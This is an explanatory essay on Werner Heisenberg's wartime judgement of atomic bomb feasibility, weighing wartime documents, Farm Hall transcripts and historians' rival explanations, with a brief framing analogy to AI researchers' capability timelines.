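# Heisenberg's 1941 atomic bomb estimate and restraint among AI researchers

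## What did physicists have to estimate before they could call a bomb feasible?

Werner Heisenberg (1901–1976) was a German theoretical physicist, a founder of quantum mechanics and a Nobel laureate, who worked on nuclear fission for the German state during the Second World War. By one well-known account, he had concluded by 1941 that an atomic bomb was possible in principle but too slow and costly for Germany to build during the war. Germany never began a large bomb project. Historians have argued for decades over whether his conclusion was a major reason for this, and whether he and his colleagues deserve credit for it. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project* (Kant, 2002) places two books from the 1990s at the extremes of the debate, with Thomas Powers portraying Heisenberg as a resistance fighter and Paul Lawrence Rose portraying him as a liar and, where the bomb was concerned,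 a poor scientist.

Like the physicists, people who build AI systems now form views about how near a dangerous ability is, and those views may affect how carefully and how quickly they work. Both cases involve a feasibility verdict, an expert judgement on whether people can build something, at what cost, and soon enough to matter.

### The physics in outline

Fission is the splitting of an atomic nucleus, usually by a neutron, and it releases energy. When a uranium nucleus splits, it also releases neutrons, and if enough of these split other nuclei, they sustain a chain reaction. Uranium-235, the isotope (variety) of uranium that fissions most readily, makes up only about 0.7% of natural uranium, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *What is a Chain Reaction?* Nearly all the rest is uranium-238.

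A reactor, which the Germans called a "uranium machine", keeps a chain reaction slow and steady so that it gives off usable heat. It also turns some of its uranium-238 into plutonium, a metal that occurs in nature only in small amounts (Idaho National Laboratory glossary). Plutonium, like uranium-235, can serve as a nuclear explosive.

Neutrons escape through the surface of a lump of material, while fission happens throughout its volume, so a lump that is too small loses too many neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. The critical mass is the smallest amount that can sustain one.

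### The people and the dates

The chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in Berlin. Hahn's former colleague Lise Meitner, by then a refugee in Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out what had happened. Niels Bohr, the Danish Nobel laureate whom many physicists of Heisenberg's generation saw as a teacher, published a fuller theory with John Wheeler on the day the war broke out.

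The scientists who studied fission for the German state from 1939 to 1945 were nicknamed the Uranium Club. Kant puts their number at not much more than seventy to a hundred, spread across universities and research institutes. Army Ordnance, the German army's weapons office, ran the project from 1939 to 1942 and called the scientists up for military service. It assigned Heisenberg to work out the theory of the reactor. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a younger colleague and friend of Heisenberg's, concluded in 1940 that a running reactor would produce a new element that could also be used as an explosive.

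Most of the dates below come from Kant. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) is the source for the order of December 1941 and the founding of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. Historian Mark Walker's *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024) is the source for the visit to Bohr.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 December 1938 | Hahn and Strassmann discover uranium fission |
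| 6 January 1939 | Their paper appears, and physicists in several countries soon see that a bomb may be possible |
| April 1939 | The education ministry hears about fission; a first, ineffective Uranium Club follows |
| September 1939 | War begins; Army Ordnance takes over and convenes a second Uranium Club, which Heisenberg joins |
| December 1939 | Heisenberg finishes a first secret report on energy from fission |
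| July 1940 | Weizsäcker writes on the new element that a reactor would produce |
| 1941 | Heisenberg and Weizsäcker visit Bohr in occupied Copenhagen |
| December 1941 | An order goes out to stop research that will not yield results in time for the war |
| February to July 1942 | After conferences in Berlin, the project passes from Army Ordnance to the civilian Reich Research Council |
| August 1942 | The United States formally establishes the Manhattan Project |
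| February 1945 | The last German reactor experiment comes close to a self-sustaining chain reaction |
| April and May 1945 | An American mission captures Hahn, Weizsäcker and others, and in early May Heisenberg |
| August 1945 | American aircraft bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki; ten German scientists hear the news at Farm Hall, an English house where British officers are secretly recording them |

### Two uncertain numbers

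To estimate the cost of a bomb in 1940, physicists had to multiply the amount of uranium-235 or plutonium it would take by the cost of obtaining each kilogram. They knew neither figure. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) attributes the "extreme uncertainty" over whether a bomb was practical at all to multiplying these two unknowns.

Physicists could calculate the critical mass in principle, but in the summer of 1940 they knew the underlying constants so poorly that their answers differed widely, according to *Statement Of The Problem*, a chapter of the official American report of 1945. They commonly estimated one to one hundred kilograms of uranium-235, and had no stock of the material to check this against. Up to 1940 the United States had produced no more than a few grams even of ordinary uranium metal, and nobody knew its melting point.

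The cost per kilogram of fissile material was no easier to estimate. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 are chemically identical, so chemists could not separate them the way they separate two elements, and hydrogen was the only element whose isotopes anyone had separated on a large scale. Plutonium looked cheaper because it is a different element from uranium, so chemists could separate the two. But making plutonium required a reactor, and in 1940 nobody could be sure that one would run.

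Multiplying the mass of material by its cost per kilogram gives the cost of a bomb. If the mass could be anywhere from 1 to 100 kilograms, and the cost per kilogram is uncertain by a factor of 40, then the total is uncertain by a factor of 4,000. A factor of 40 is plausible, since by Ord's reckoning a British committee in 1941 underestimated the cost of a uranium-235 plant by more than that. If the most hopeful estimate were $1 million, the least hopeful would be $4 billion, about twice what the United States spent on its entire programme up to August 1945. Two competent physicists could start from the same published data and give their governments opposite advice.

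The formula also understates the cost of the first bomb. About two thirds of the American money went into building the facilities, so a government had to commit most of the cost before it had anything to show for it. Ord compares this to an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays their bid, even those who win nothing. A cautious estimate appeals to an official in that position because everyone sees a failed project but may never learn of a missed opportunity.

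The time estimate also depended on *m*, the mass of material needed for a bomb. If a plant produces material at a rate *r*, the wait for a first bomb is roughly the time to build the plant plus *m*/*r*. An adviser who put *m* ten times too high would either overestimate the production time tenfold or ask for a plant ten times larger than necessary.

The adviser then had to compare the wait for a bomb with the expected length of the war, which was not a physics question. Popp and colleagues observe that a bomb seemed unnecessary to Germany after the quick defeat of France in 1940. A weapon that takes years to build, even a cheap one, is less useful if the war is expected to be short. By December 1941 the Russian front was deteriorating, and the order to drop slow research made this comparison official policy.

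In hindsight, we can roughly compare how long a bomb took to develop with how long Germany had. Ord counts six and a half years from the discovery of fission to a working American bomb. Germany surrendered a little under six and a half years after Hahn's discovery, so a German programme at the American pace would have finished just too late. Popp and colleagues argue that Germany would have needed several bombs by the end of 1944 at the latest to change the course of the war. But the American total includes three years in which the government committed little and the programme spent only $15 million. Popp and colleagues think a well-organised and well-funded effort could have done the early research much faster.

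### Three questions in one verdict

Physicists judging whether a bomb was feasible had to estimate whether it was possible in principle, whether their country had the resources to build it, and whether it would be ready in time. In the winter of 1941–42, Army Ordnance first asked its scientists when to expect nuclear weapons. Walker's *Nazis and the Bomb*, an essay for a 2005 television broadcast, summarises their reply as saying that they could build atomic bombs in principle, but that the work would need a great deal of resources and the weapons would not be ready any time soon. How far Heisenberg shared this view, and what calculations lay behind it, are separate questions.

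Physicists can judge by themselves whether a bomb is possible in principle, but whether a country can afford one depends on the size of its economy and on what else its government wants. Bohr remarked in 1939 that nobody could do it without turning the United States "into one huge factory", so he accepted that a bomb was possible in principle but not that it was affordable. Ord calculates that the American programme took about 0.4% of national output and 0.2% of the workforce at its peak, and that its whole cost equalled nine days of American war spending. Germany had a smaller economy, but it spent 2 billion marks on the V-2 rocket, which Popp and colleagues judge to be about the same burden as 2 billion dollars for the United States. They put the budget for German nuclear research at around 10 million marks.

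Besides money, the supply of physicists was a constraint. Ord notes that all the scientific work of the Manhattan Project made up about 8% of its cost, yet no country could have found many more first-rate physicists during the war, and radar and other projects needed the same people.

The time needed to build a bomb is the hardest estimate to treat as a plain matter of fact, because it depends on how hard people try. *Statement Of The Problem* states that time and money depended on policy decisions as well as on unknown science. American scientists in 1940 therefore estimated little beyond what it would take to learn whether a chain reaction in ordinary uranium would work, which they put at about a year and $100,000. An adviser who says a bomb will not be ready in time may be assuming that the government will spend little. If the government then spends little because of the advice, the forecast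 comes true, and nobody learns whether a larger effort would have succeeded.

### Restraint, not trying and relaxation

Three terms help distinguish the reasons a country might not build a bomb. *Restraint* means not building something despite believing it could be built in time. *Not trying* means not building something because the attempt looks pointless, regardless of whether it seems moral. *Relaxation* means carrying on with related work without precautions because the danger seems distant.

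A driver who is late for a ferry keeps to the speed limit. She shows restraint if she thinks that speeding would get her there in time. If she thinks the ferry will have gone whatever she does, she is merely not trying. Someone watching from the roadside couldn't tell which it was, but the difference may show when the radio announces that the ferry is running half an hour late. A restrained driver will go on as before, while one who wasn't trying may well speed up. Relaxation is a separate matter. A driver is relaxed if she notices that her brakes are soft but drives on without having a mechanic look at them, because the steep hill down to the harbour is fifty miles off.

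For the German physicists, the corresponding test is what they would have done had they believed that a bomb was quick and cheap to build. That is difficult to establish, since people can both dislike a project and think it hopeless. Hahn, for example, recalled in a diary entry about the day of Hiroshima, quoted by Kant, that he had been happy to hear around 1940 that a bomb could come only after a working reactor, and that even the reactor was years away. He wrote this in hindsight, when he had every reason to remember it that way. But even if his memory was accurate, the estimate had spared him a decision about the bomb, and restraint in the strict sense requires such a decision.

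The physicist Max von Laue was held at Farm Hall although he had taken no part in the uranium work. In a 1959 letter, also in Kant, he recalled that his colleagues had developed a version of events at table that combined two reasons for not wanting the bomb. Either they could not build it during the expected length of the war, or they did not want it at all. The first reason explains why someone did not try, while the second shows restraint only if that person also thought the bomb was within reach.

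There may be a German example of relaxation too. Reactor research continued after the army gave up the project in 1942, and a working reactor would have produced plutonium. A physicist who thought the bomb would not come until a later decade could work on the reactor without asking who would control the plutonium.

The AI case requires four more terms. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI system that could cause severe harm through misuse or loss of control. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a company has said it will add safeguards or stop. A timeline is a person's estimate of when a given AI capability will arrive. It corresponds to "in time" for the bomb, except that there is no war whose end would make a late arrival harmless.

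## What did Heisenberg conclude, when, and on what basis?

The familiar short version of Heisenberg's conclusion dates from long after the war. Klaus Gottstein, a physicist who worked at Heisenberg's institute from 1950 to 1970, repeated it in 2016 and added that Heisenberg thought a bomb was probably beyond the means of Germany's enemies too. Gottstein had asked Heisenberg about the war in person and wanted to correct what he saw as misrepresentations. His account is therefore a good guide to how Heisenberg remembered 1941, but we need the wartime papers to establish what Heisenberg thought at the time.

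### From the 1939 report to the letter of October 1941

Heisenberg finished the first part of his secret report for Army Ordnance on 6 December 1939 and the second on 29 February 1940. In the summary of the first part, which Kant prints in German, he wrote that fission could supply energy on a large scale. He also wrote that enriching the uranium, or raising its share of uranium-235, was the surest route to a reactor and the only way to make explosives several powers of ten stronger than any in existence. So he had accepted that a bomb was possible in principle by the end of 1939, two years before the date usually given for his verdict.

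Heisenberg did not say how much uranium-235 a bomb would take, what it would cost or when it might be ready. Meyer and Schwarz (2015), in *The Theory of Nuclear Explosives That Heisenberg Did not Present*, found that he discussed explosives on only two of the report's 41 pages and gave no mathematics to support what he wrote about them. He kept to his assignment, the theory of the reactor.

Plutonium then offered a way to avoid separating uranium-235. Historians disagree about how much of this Weizsäcker understood in July 1940. Kant finds only element 93 in Weizsäcker's paper, which decays into plutonium too quickly to be useful itself. Walker (2005), in *Eine Waffenschmiede?*, credits him with plutonium itself, element 94. By 1941, Weizsäcker had written a patent application for a reactor, explaining that the new elements it produced could be used as explosives.

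Walker writes in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb* (1990) that the Germans had established by the end of 1941 that a reactor was feasible, at almost exactly the same time as the Americans and the British. In a 1948 letter, which Walker summarises, Heisenberg recalled knowing near the end of 1941 that a reactor would work and that nuclear weapons were probably possible. But in 1967, in Joseph Ermenc's *Interview mit Werner Heisenberg*, he tied the same realisation to the success of a Leipzig experiment called L-IV, which Popp and colleagues date to about May 1942. The army had already given up the project by then.

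The strongest wartime evidence that Heisenberg reached a conclusion in 1941 is a private letter. On 1 October, within weeks of seeing Bohr in Copenhagen, he wrote to his friend Hermann Heimpel that using atomic energy for large-scale destruction was *Phantasterei*, or "imagination run wild" in Gottstein's translation. He did not rule it out for the distant future. Gottstein takes the word from another scholar's introduction to one of Heisenberg's manuscripts, and he cites no other wartime document that dates the conclusion to 1941. He reports no estimate in the letter. Heisenberg was also doing secret work for the army and had good reason to make it sound harmless to a friend.

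### What the army and the ministers heard

Army Ordnance reviewed the project that winter. An unsigned 144-page report, dated February 1942, put the critical mass at 10 to 100 kilograms. Walker thinks Kurt Diebner, the physicist who managed the project for the army, and some of the younger scientists probably wrote it. They admitted that a bomb was possible but rather distant, which agrees with Heisenberg's later account. They still strongly recommended that the army spend more, on an industrial effort to build a reactor and produce fissile material.

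Their case for a bomb was thin. They wrote that they could not yet reliably assess the prospects of making a nuclear explosive. They praised plutonium in the introduction and the conclusion, but Popp and colleagues found no work on it in the technical chapters, which draw on 140 secret reports. Popp and colleagues also found no work on the physics of an explosive, beyond some early pages on a runaway reactor. Nobody has found a calculation behind the range of 10 to 100 kilograms.

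The army decided against the industrial effort. Walker attributes this to the urgent military situation, competing demands on resources and a shortage of critical materials. Heisenberg wrote in 1946 that the decision resulted from a meeting with Albert Speer, the armaments minister, in June 1942. Walker disagrees, saying that Army Ordnance alone made the decision more than half a year before that meeting. He also says the army considered the long report first, which is hard to reconcile with that timing because the report is dated February. But whether the decision came before or after the report, the army made it before Heisenberg spoke to Speer.

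Heisenberg did speak to senior officials on 26 February, in a lecture at the House of German Research in Berlin. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, had sent his regrets. The text appeared in English in 1995 as *A Lecture on Bomb Physics*, with an introduction by Heisenberg's biographer David Cassidy. To explain a chain reaction to laymen, he compared neutrons to a population in which fission was marriage and capture by a nucleus was death. In ordinary uranium, deaths far outnumber births, so the population dies out. Heisenberg said that pure uranium-235 would be an explosive "of unimaginable force", though "very hard to obtain", and that a working reactor would produce element 94, very probably just as powerful and much easier to get. He added that the Americans seemed to be putting considerable emphasis on uranium-235.

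The lecture contains no critical mass, cost or date. Cassidy judges it accurate on bomb physics in all essentials "as far as it goes", apart from a mistake about how a reactor would regulate itself. An official who heard it would have learned that a bomb was possible and difficult, but not that Germany could not build one in time. Heisenberg wanted money for his research, and at Farm Hall he remembered the lecture as the occasion that first brought in large funds. In October he had called the idea a fantasy in a letter to a friend, and less than five months later he was describing the explosive to officials who could fund the work. He had a reason to understate the prospect of a bomb to his friend and to overstate it to the officials.

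### The June meeting and the dates for an American bomb

On 4 June 1942 Heisenberg addressed Speer and a group of military commanders. The text of his talk survives among papers that Soviet forces took from Berlin at the end of the war. Walker reports that German historians have had copies since 2004. The discussion is known only from people's memories.

Supposedly, Field Marshal Erhard Milch asked Heisenberg how large a bomb would have to be to destroy a city like London, and Heisenberg answered that it would be about the size of a pineapple. Meyer and Schwarz trace the only original written record of this to an interview that Heisenberg gave the writer David Irving in the 1960s. Another physicist, Erich Bagge, remembered the comparison being to a football.

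Milch also asked how soon the Americans could have a bomb. Heisenberg told Ermenc that he and his colleagues had told Milch the Americans could not have a reactor before the end of 1942 or a bomb before the summer of 1944. He said they had deliberately given early dates so that nobody could accuse them of failing to give warning. Among themselves they thought the Americans would need at least three or four years. He recalled that their estimate for Germany was one to three years to collect material for the reactor and another three to make enough plutonium, which they gave to the government as "five years or so." He added that Speer had since given a magazine the same figure.

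These forecasts match the real dates well, but Heisenberg was speaking in 1967, when anyone could look those dates up. The first American reactor started in December 1942, and the first bomb was ready in July 1945, three years and a month after the meeting. His behaviour at Farm Hall fits the forecasts badly. If he had expected an American bomb in 1945 or 1946, the news from Hiroshima should have seemed plausible to him, yet at first he insisted that the bomb had nothing to do with atoms. There may be an innocent explanation. Samuel Goudsmit, the physicist who interrogated him in May 1945, was bound by secrecy and had told him that the Americans had made no effort in that direction.

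The table compares the wartime documents with what people said afterwards.

| Part of the verdict | Wartime document | Later recollection |
|---|---|---|
| A bomb is possible in principle | Report of December 1939; lecture of February 1942 | Letter of 1948; interview of 1967 |
| It belongs to the distant future | Letter of October 1941, known at second hand | Interview of 1967 |
| It needs 10 to 100 kg of fissile material | Unsigned army report of February 1942 | The "pineapple" answer to Milch |
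| Germany would need about five years | None cited | Interview of 1967 |
| The Americans could not have a bomb before summer 1944 | None cited | Interview of 1967 |
| It would take more than Germany could spare in wartime | None by Heisenberg cited; Army Ordnance decided against an industrial effort partly on these grounds | Memorandum by the Farm Hall scientists, August 1945; Gottstein |

In their memorandum of 8 August 1945, two days after Hiroshima, the ten scientists stated that a bomb had not seemed feasible with the technical means available in Germany. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (2022) points out that this account differed in some respects from what they had said to each other over the previous two days.

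Heisenberg's conclusion that a bomb was possible is therefore well documented, but his estimates of how long it would take to build come from memory. He seems never to have estimated what it would cost.

### Did he ever work out the critical mass?

If Heisenberg thought a bomb needed tons of uranium-235, he would have had to judge it hopeless at almost any cost per kilogram, and that judgment would have rested on an error. The evidence that he made this error comes mostly from one evening at Farm Hall. *Bomb Apologetics* (Bernstein and Cassidy, 1995) prints the relevant conversations.

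Hahn announced the news of Hiroshima at dinner on 6 August 1945. Heisenberg said he could believe that the Americans had ten tons of enriched uranium, but not ten tons of pure uranium-235. Hahn objected that Heisenberg used to tell him 50 kilograms were enough, and was now talking about two tons. Heisenberg would not commit to a figure, saying it might be "50, 500 or 5000 kilograms" and that they did not know the order of magnitude.

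At nine o'clock a BBC broadcast removed any doubt that the bomb was nuclear. Later that night Heisenberg told Hahn that "quite honestly I have never worked it out", because he had never believed that anyone could obtain pure uranium-235. He then improvised an estimate of about a ton. Bernstein and Cassidy reject his method and note that he also made an arithmetic error. His own numbers give 13 tons, more than any bomber of the war could carry. Eight days after Hiroshima he lectured his fellow prisoners on the problem and treated it much better.

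In *Heisenberg, the bomb and the historical record* (1999), a letter to *Nature*, Rose wrote that Heisenberg had calculated the critical mass as tons and that the Farm Hall transcripts fully demonstrate the mistake. In his 1998 book, he traced the mistake back to the beginning of the war. Meyer and Schwarz checked this against Heisenberg's 1939 report and concluded that Rose had misread one of its ratios. In their reading, Heisenberg had written about neutrons escaping from a reactor and had not derived any critical mass for a bomb.

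The physicist Hans Bethe, who had worked on the American bomb, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same evening. In *The German Uranium Project* (2000), he argued that Heisenberg cannot have been working on bombs during the war, because he did not know how to calculate the critical mass in 1945. Popp and colleagues agree that Heisenberg had never attempted the calculation, which they find unsurprising because his task was to design a source of heat. Bernstein and Cassidy likewise find no convincing evidence that he had done it before August 1945.

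Meyer and Schwarz think Heisenberg knew more than he admitted. Following Walker, they attribute the army report's range of 10 to 100 kilograms to him, regardless of who wrote the report. The inventor Manfred von Ardenne also remembered Heisenberg and Hahn telling him that a few kilograms would be enough. On their theory, Heisenberg talked of tons at dinner because the British might be listening and he wanted to keep German knowledge as a bargaining chip. But a month earlier, he had laughed when Diebner wondered aloud about hidden microphones. Meyer and Schwarz also need a separate explanation for the ton he mentioned to Hahn after the broadcast, and suggest that he was simplifying for a chemist. Bernstein and Cassidy call it absurd to suppose that he was still hiding a deeper understanding that night. Gottstein does not rule out the theory, but thinks it more likely that Heisenberg had only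 ever made a rough estimate and had forgotten it after three years of other work.

None of these readings can rely too heavily on the transcript's exact words. Physics Today explains that the British reused the recording discs, transcribed only what interested them, and kept most of that only in English translation. In the transcript, Heisenberg says ten tons and Hahn answers as though he had said two, so one of the numbers may be wrong.

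Gottstein's explanation needs the fewest assumptions. Hahn had no obvious reason to invent the 50-kilogram figure, and it falls within the range in the army report. This evidence counts against Rose's idea that Germany failed to build a bomb because Heisenberg believed it would take tons of material. But if Heisenberg could go from 50 kilograms to a ton without noticing the conflict until Hahn pointed it out, he had probably never relied on either figure. American physicists had guessed one to one hundred kilograms in the summer of 1940, and the Germans' estimate was not much better in 1942.

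Heisenberg's excuse to Hahn was that he had thought uranium-235 so hard to obtain that he never worked out how much of it a bomb would take. Skipping the calculation makes sense if the material is unobtainable, but that reasoning does not apply to plutonium, which he had described to officials in February 1942 as much easier to get.

### Was the verdict right?

Popp and colleagues tested the verdict in 2026 by comparing American spending on the bombs with German spending on the V-2 rocket, Germany's largest weapons project. The Americans made uranium-235 at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and plutonium at Hanford, Washington State, and designed the bombs at Los Alamos. The table converts the American costs into marks at the 1940 rate of 2.5 marks to the dollar.

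| Project | Cost in dollars | Cost in marks | Compared with the V-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, total | 2 billion | 5 billion | 2.5 times |
| Oak Ridge | 1.2 billion | 3 billion | 1.5 times |
| Hanford | 390 million | about 1 billion | half |
| Los Alamos | 74 million | 185 million | about a tenth |
| V-2 rocket | | 2 billion | |
| German nuclear research | | 10 million | one two-hundredth |

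Popp and colleagues write that Oak Ridge cost three times as much as the V-2. This looks like a slip, because the exchange rate behind their figure for Hanford gives a ratio of one and a half. Even the lower figure would have been a huge sum for Germany, whose economy in 1940 was about 44% the size of the American one, but cost alone does not settle the question.

The labour and electricity required strengthen the case against a uranium bomb. The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in mid-1944, and some 485,000 had worked on it by August 1945, roughly one American in 250. Two of the plants at Oak Ridge each took nearly 20,000 construction workers to build. The V-2 programme used about 60,000 concentration camp prisoners and forced labourers, a third of whom died, and Popp and colleagues treat 60,000 as the most workers a German bomb project could have had. By the end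 of the war Oak Ridge was consuming close to 1% of American electricity, equal to about 3% of what Germany generated in 1943. A site that size would also have been an easy target for Allied bombers.

Heisenberg mentioned a similar scale at Farm Hall, when he said he and his colleagues would not have had the "moral courage" in 1942 to ask the government for 120,000 men. He had just listened to a broadcast about the Manhattan Project, so the number probably came from the American project and is not evidence of a wartime estimate.

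German scientists were also a long way from producing uranium-235. They gave up one method of separating it in the autumn of 1941 and were only starting on another. This may have contributed to the tone of Heisenberg's letter that October. Popp and colleagues conclude that a uranium bomb was out of reach and that Heisenberg was "entirely correct" about this.

Popp and colleagues are less categorical about plutonium. Hanford and Los Alamos together cost the equivalent of about 1.2 billion marks, well under the cost of the V-2, and Hanford's average workforce was 22,500. Germany might have managed that, but it was short of time. Popp and colleagues assume that Germany needed several bombs by about June 1944, before the Allies landed in Normandy. The Americans took three years to produce four bombs after they formally set up their project. Even with faster preliminary research than the Americans,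 the Germans would have had to begin by about mid-1940, when the possibility of plutonium first emerged. Popp and colleagues call success on that schedule very unlikely but not totally impossible.

Even this assumes that nothing went seriously wrong. A German programme would probably have had to put its reactors and chemical plants underground to protect them from air raids, and would have needed far more material than the country produced. German industry made about 13.7 tonnes of uranium metal during the whole war, while a single American pilot reactor held 100 tonnes.

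The mid-1940 deadline depends on what the bombs were for. A government content with one bomb at any time before the surrender in May 1945 could have started almost a year later, in 1941. Popp and colleagues would object, probably rightly, that a single bomb so late would not have saved Germany, but the deadline is still partly a judgement about strategy. They also use the American project as their benchmark, and it had safe sites and plenty of money from 1942 on. A German project would probably have been slower.

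By this reckoning Heisenberg's conclusion was right when he reached it, because in the autumn of 1941 a uranium bomb was unattainable and it was already about a year too late to start on plutonium. His reasons were weaker. Bernstein and Cassidy think the Germans persuaded themselves partly by sound economics and partly by overestimating technical difficulties. Popp and colleagues stress that nobody in Germany ever wrote an assessment, of the kind a government could base a decision on, of how a bomb would work and what it would do. In Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls had written one in a few days in the spring of 1940. A similar German paper would have been most useful that summer, when a plutonium programme still had a slim chance, but France had just fallen, the army expected a short war, and nobody asked for one.

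## Did the verdict hold the German physicists back, or spare them the choice?

Army Ordnance first asked its scientists about a timetable on 5 December 1941, two days before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. Walker writes that it asked the directors of the institutes working on uranium when the new weapons would be ready and whether they could help decide the war. The German advance into Russia had stalled, and Popp and de Klerk (2023) report in *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)* that the army now had to concentrate on projects that would yield results within about nine months.

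No physicist could have promised a bomb in nine months. In a progress report written eight days earlier, Heisenberg urged the army to get a first self-sustaining reactor running as soon as possible, but he gave no firm dates and did not mention explosives. Erich Schumann, the head of the army's research department, used to call the project "atomic nonsense" and proposed handing it back to the Reich Research Council. General Emil Leeb, who had run Army Ordnance since April 1940, readily agreed. After the war, Leeb recorded that his office had not expected its research resources to produce an atomic bomb during the war.

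The physicists' estimate was one reason for the army's decision, though the army might have decided the same way without it. A nine-month deadline rules out a weapon two years away as well as one five years away. But officials did make exceptions. In Der Spiegel's *Interview with the Spiegel Magazine* (1967), Heisenberg said the rocket engineers had kept their project going by promising results in one to two years. Physicists who badly wanted a bomb could have tried something similar. Popp and de Klerk find no member of the Uranium Club who argued for a bomb project, although the army's long report of February 1942 did ask for an industrial effort to produce fissile material.

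The decision also put the scientists' positions at risk. The army called up Weizsäcker and the Hamburg chemist Paul Harteck, and Heisenberg and a colleague had to use their contacts among senior officers to get the orders cancelled. Walker writes that the scientists now had to sell the importance of their work or lose their exemption from military service. They were under this pressure whenever they spoke to officials in 1942.

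### Five explanations

The journalist Robert Jungk, a German Jew who had fled the Nazis, gave the most flattering account of the physicists in *Brighter than a Thousand Suns* (1956). He wrote that they had conspired to keep the bomb from Hitler. Thomas Powers made a similar case for Heisenberg in *Heisenberg's War* (1993). Powers relies partly on an April 1941 letter from Rudolf Ladenburg, a German physicist in American exile, which relayed a message that a colleague newly arrived from Berlin had brought from someone else there. The message was that Heisenberg was trying to delay work on a uranium bomb as much as possible because he feared the consequences of success, but that he had to obey orders, and that the Americans should hurry.

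This evidence is valuable because it dates from before Hiroshima, when nobody yet needed an excuse. But it is third-hand, and Walker, after comparing it with the records of Heisenberg's work, concludes that Heisenberg did not delay the project at any point in the war. Walker grants that Heisenberg could have pushed nuclear weapons further than he did.

Jungk later called his book an "example of the temptation of wishful thinking in history". Physics Today reports that Jungk felt Heisenberg and Weizsäcker had misled him with a story of resistance, but Gottstein (2016), in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)*, says that Jungk embellished what they told him. After seeing the account in print, Heisenberg wrote to Jungk that he did not want people to think he had resisted Hitler. Jungk printed part of the letter in the Danish edition but left this out.

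Goudsmit, who interrogated Heisenberg in 1945, argued in his memoir *Alsos* (1947) that the Germans failed because they did not understand the physics, and that they made up the story of a peaceful reactor afterwards. Rose argued much the same in 1998 and portrayed Heisenberg as a Nazi sympathiser. Their best evidence is Heisenberg's confusion about the critical mass on the night of Hiroshima. That confusion could have ruined a bomb project, but Germany did not have one. It also did not cause the army to withdraw, since the army's own estimate of the critical mass was far lower.

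Walker rejects both accounts. In his view, officials and scientists thought nuclear weapons would come too late for a war they expected to win quickly, and the scientists did not conspire to withhold them. Popp and colleagues quote his 2024 book, which concludes that whether the physicists tried to build a bomb "depends on the meaning of 'try'". The state never made the industrial effort that a bomb required, so in that sense Germany did not try. But Walker thinks the scientists did try in the sense of making as much progress as possible with the available resources.

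Weizsäcker is Walker's strongest example. He filed a patent application that covered the use of plutonium in a bomb, and in early September 1941, shortly before he and Heisenberg left for Copenhagen, he sent the German military a Swedish newspaper's report on Allied bomb work. In an interview published in 1993, he said he had dreamed that the highest authorities, including Hitler, would have to talk to him if he was one of the few people who understood how to make a bomb. Two years earlier he had admitted that this was crazy, an admission that is credible because it made him look bad.

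Walker's own findings also complicate his conclusion. When Weizsäcker's colleague Karl Wirtz applied for a reactor patent in late August 1941, he left out any mention of explosives, and from then on the word "bomb" almost vanished from the institute's official language. Walker reads this as a sign of growing ambivalence. The scientists could have worked hard on the reactor while becoming less keen on the weapon it could lead to.

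In a 1992 exchange in The New York Review of Books, Heisenberg's son Martin and Jeremy Bernstein gave conflicting accounts of largely the same reactor research. Martin wrote that his father had never worked towards a bomb, and that the physicists had asked for less than a thousandth of the Manhattan Project's budget. Bernstein called the first claim "total nonsense", because the physicists had worked enthusiastically until 1942 and knew that a reactor would give them plutonium.

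Popp and de Klerk think the scientists shied away from success, even with the reactor. They list twelve peculiarities of the project that all slowed it down. Germany had no working cyclotron, a particle accelerator needed to study plutonium, until the autumn of 1944. When Speer offered in June 1942 to have cyclotrons built as large as the American ones, Heisenberg declined, saying that Germany lacked the experience. But at least one German physicist had already worked with cyclotrons in California and Paris. In 1940 Harteck proposed a cheap experiment that might have demonstrated a chain reaction early, and asked for all the available uranium. He needed at least 12 tonnes of uranium oxide but got 185 kilograms. Heisenberg admitted after the war that he had opposed the experiment because Harteck wanted to "do the whole project at once".

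Popp and de Klerk infer that "there must have been a strategy" from the fact that every peculiarity of the project caused delay. This inference is too quick, because a small, poorly coordinated project that its sponsors did not value would also have been slow in many ways, and anyone listing its oddities would mostly list delays. Rivalry could also explain some of the delays. Walker describes Heisenberg using his prestige to forestall reactor experiments by Harteck and another rival, and Wirtz thought it possible that Diebner blocked Harteck because Diebner wanted to do such experiments himself. Popp and de Klerk object that an official of Diebner's rank could not have risked blocking a breakthrough out of selfishness. They conclude that Army Ordnance must also have wanted to avoid a bomb programme, because it would have drained resources from more useful weapons. But they acknowledge that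 they cannot prove this, since none of the office's internal documents survive. If they are right, the army held back to save resources rather than out of scruple.

Gottstein's explanation is simpler. According to him, Heisenberg honestly found that a bomb would take too long, the government accepted this, and Heisenberg was happy because he no longer had to choose between building a bomb and risking his life by refusing. Scruples, sabotage and incompetence had nothing to do with the outcome. Gottstein was a former colleague of Heisenberg's and may have been too ready to accept an account that clears him of every charge, though it also denies Heisenberg the heroism that Jungk credited him with. *An Explosive of Quite Unimaginable Force* (Noll, 2013), a student seminar paper, quotes a remark that Heisenberg reportedly made to his wife in 1942: "these facts spare us from having to make a real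 decision". If he did say this, he did not invent his relief after the war.

### What they told each other at Farm Hall

After the nine o'clock broadcast on 6 August 1945, the prisoners discussed why Germany had not built a bomb. The American Institute of Physics' *Farm Hall Transcripts* reproduces part of the conversation. Weizsäcker said he believed the physicists had not wanted to build a bomb "on principle", and would have succeeded if they had wanted Germany to win the war. Hahn replied, "I don't believe that, but I am thankful we didn't succeed."

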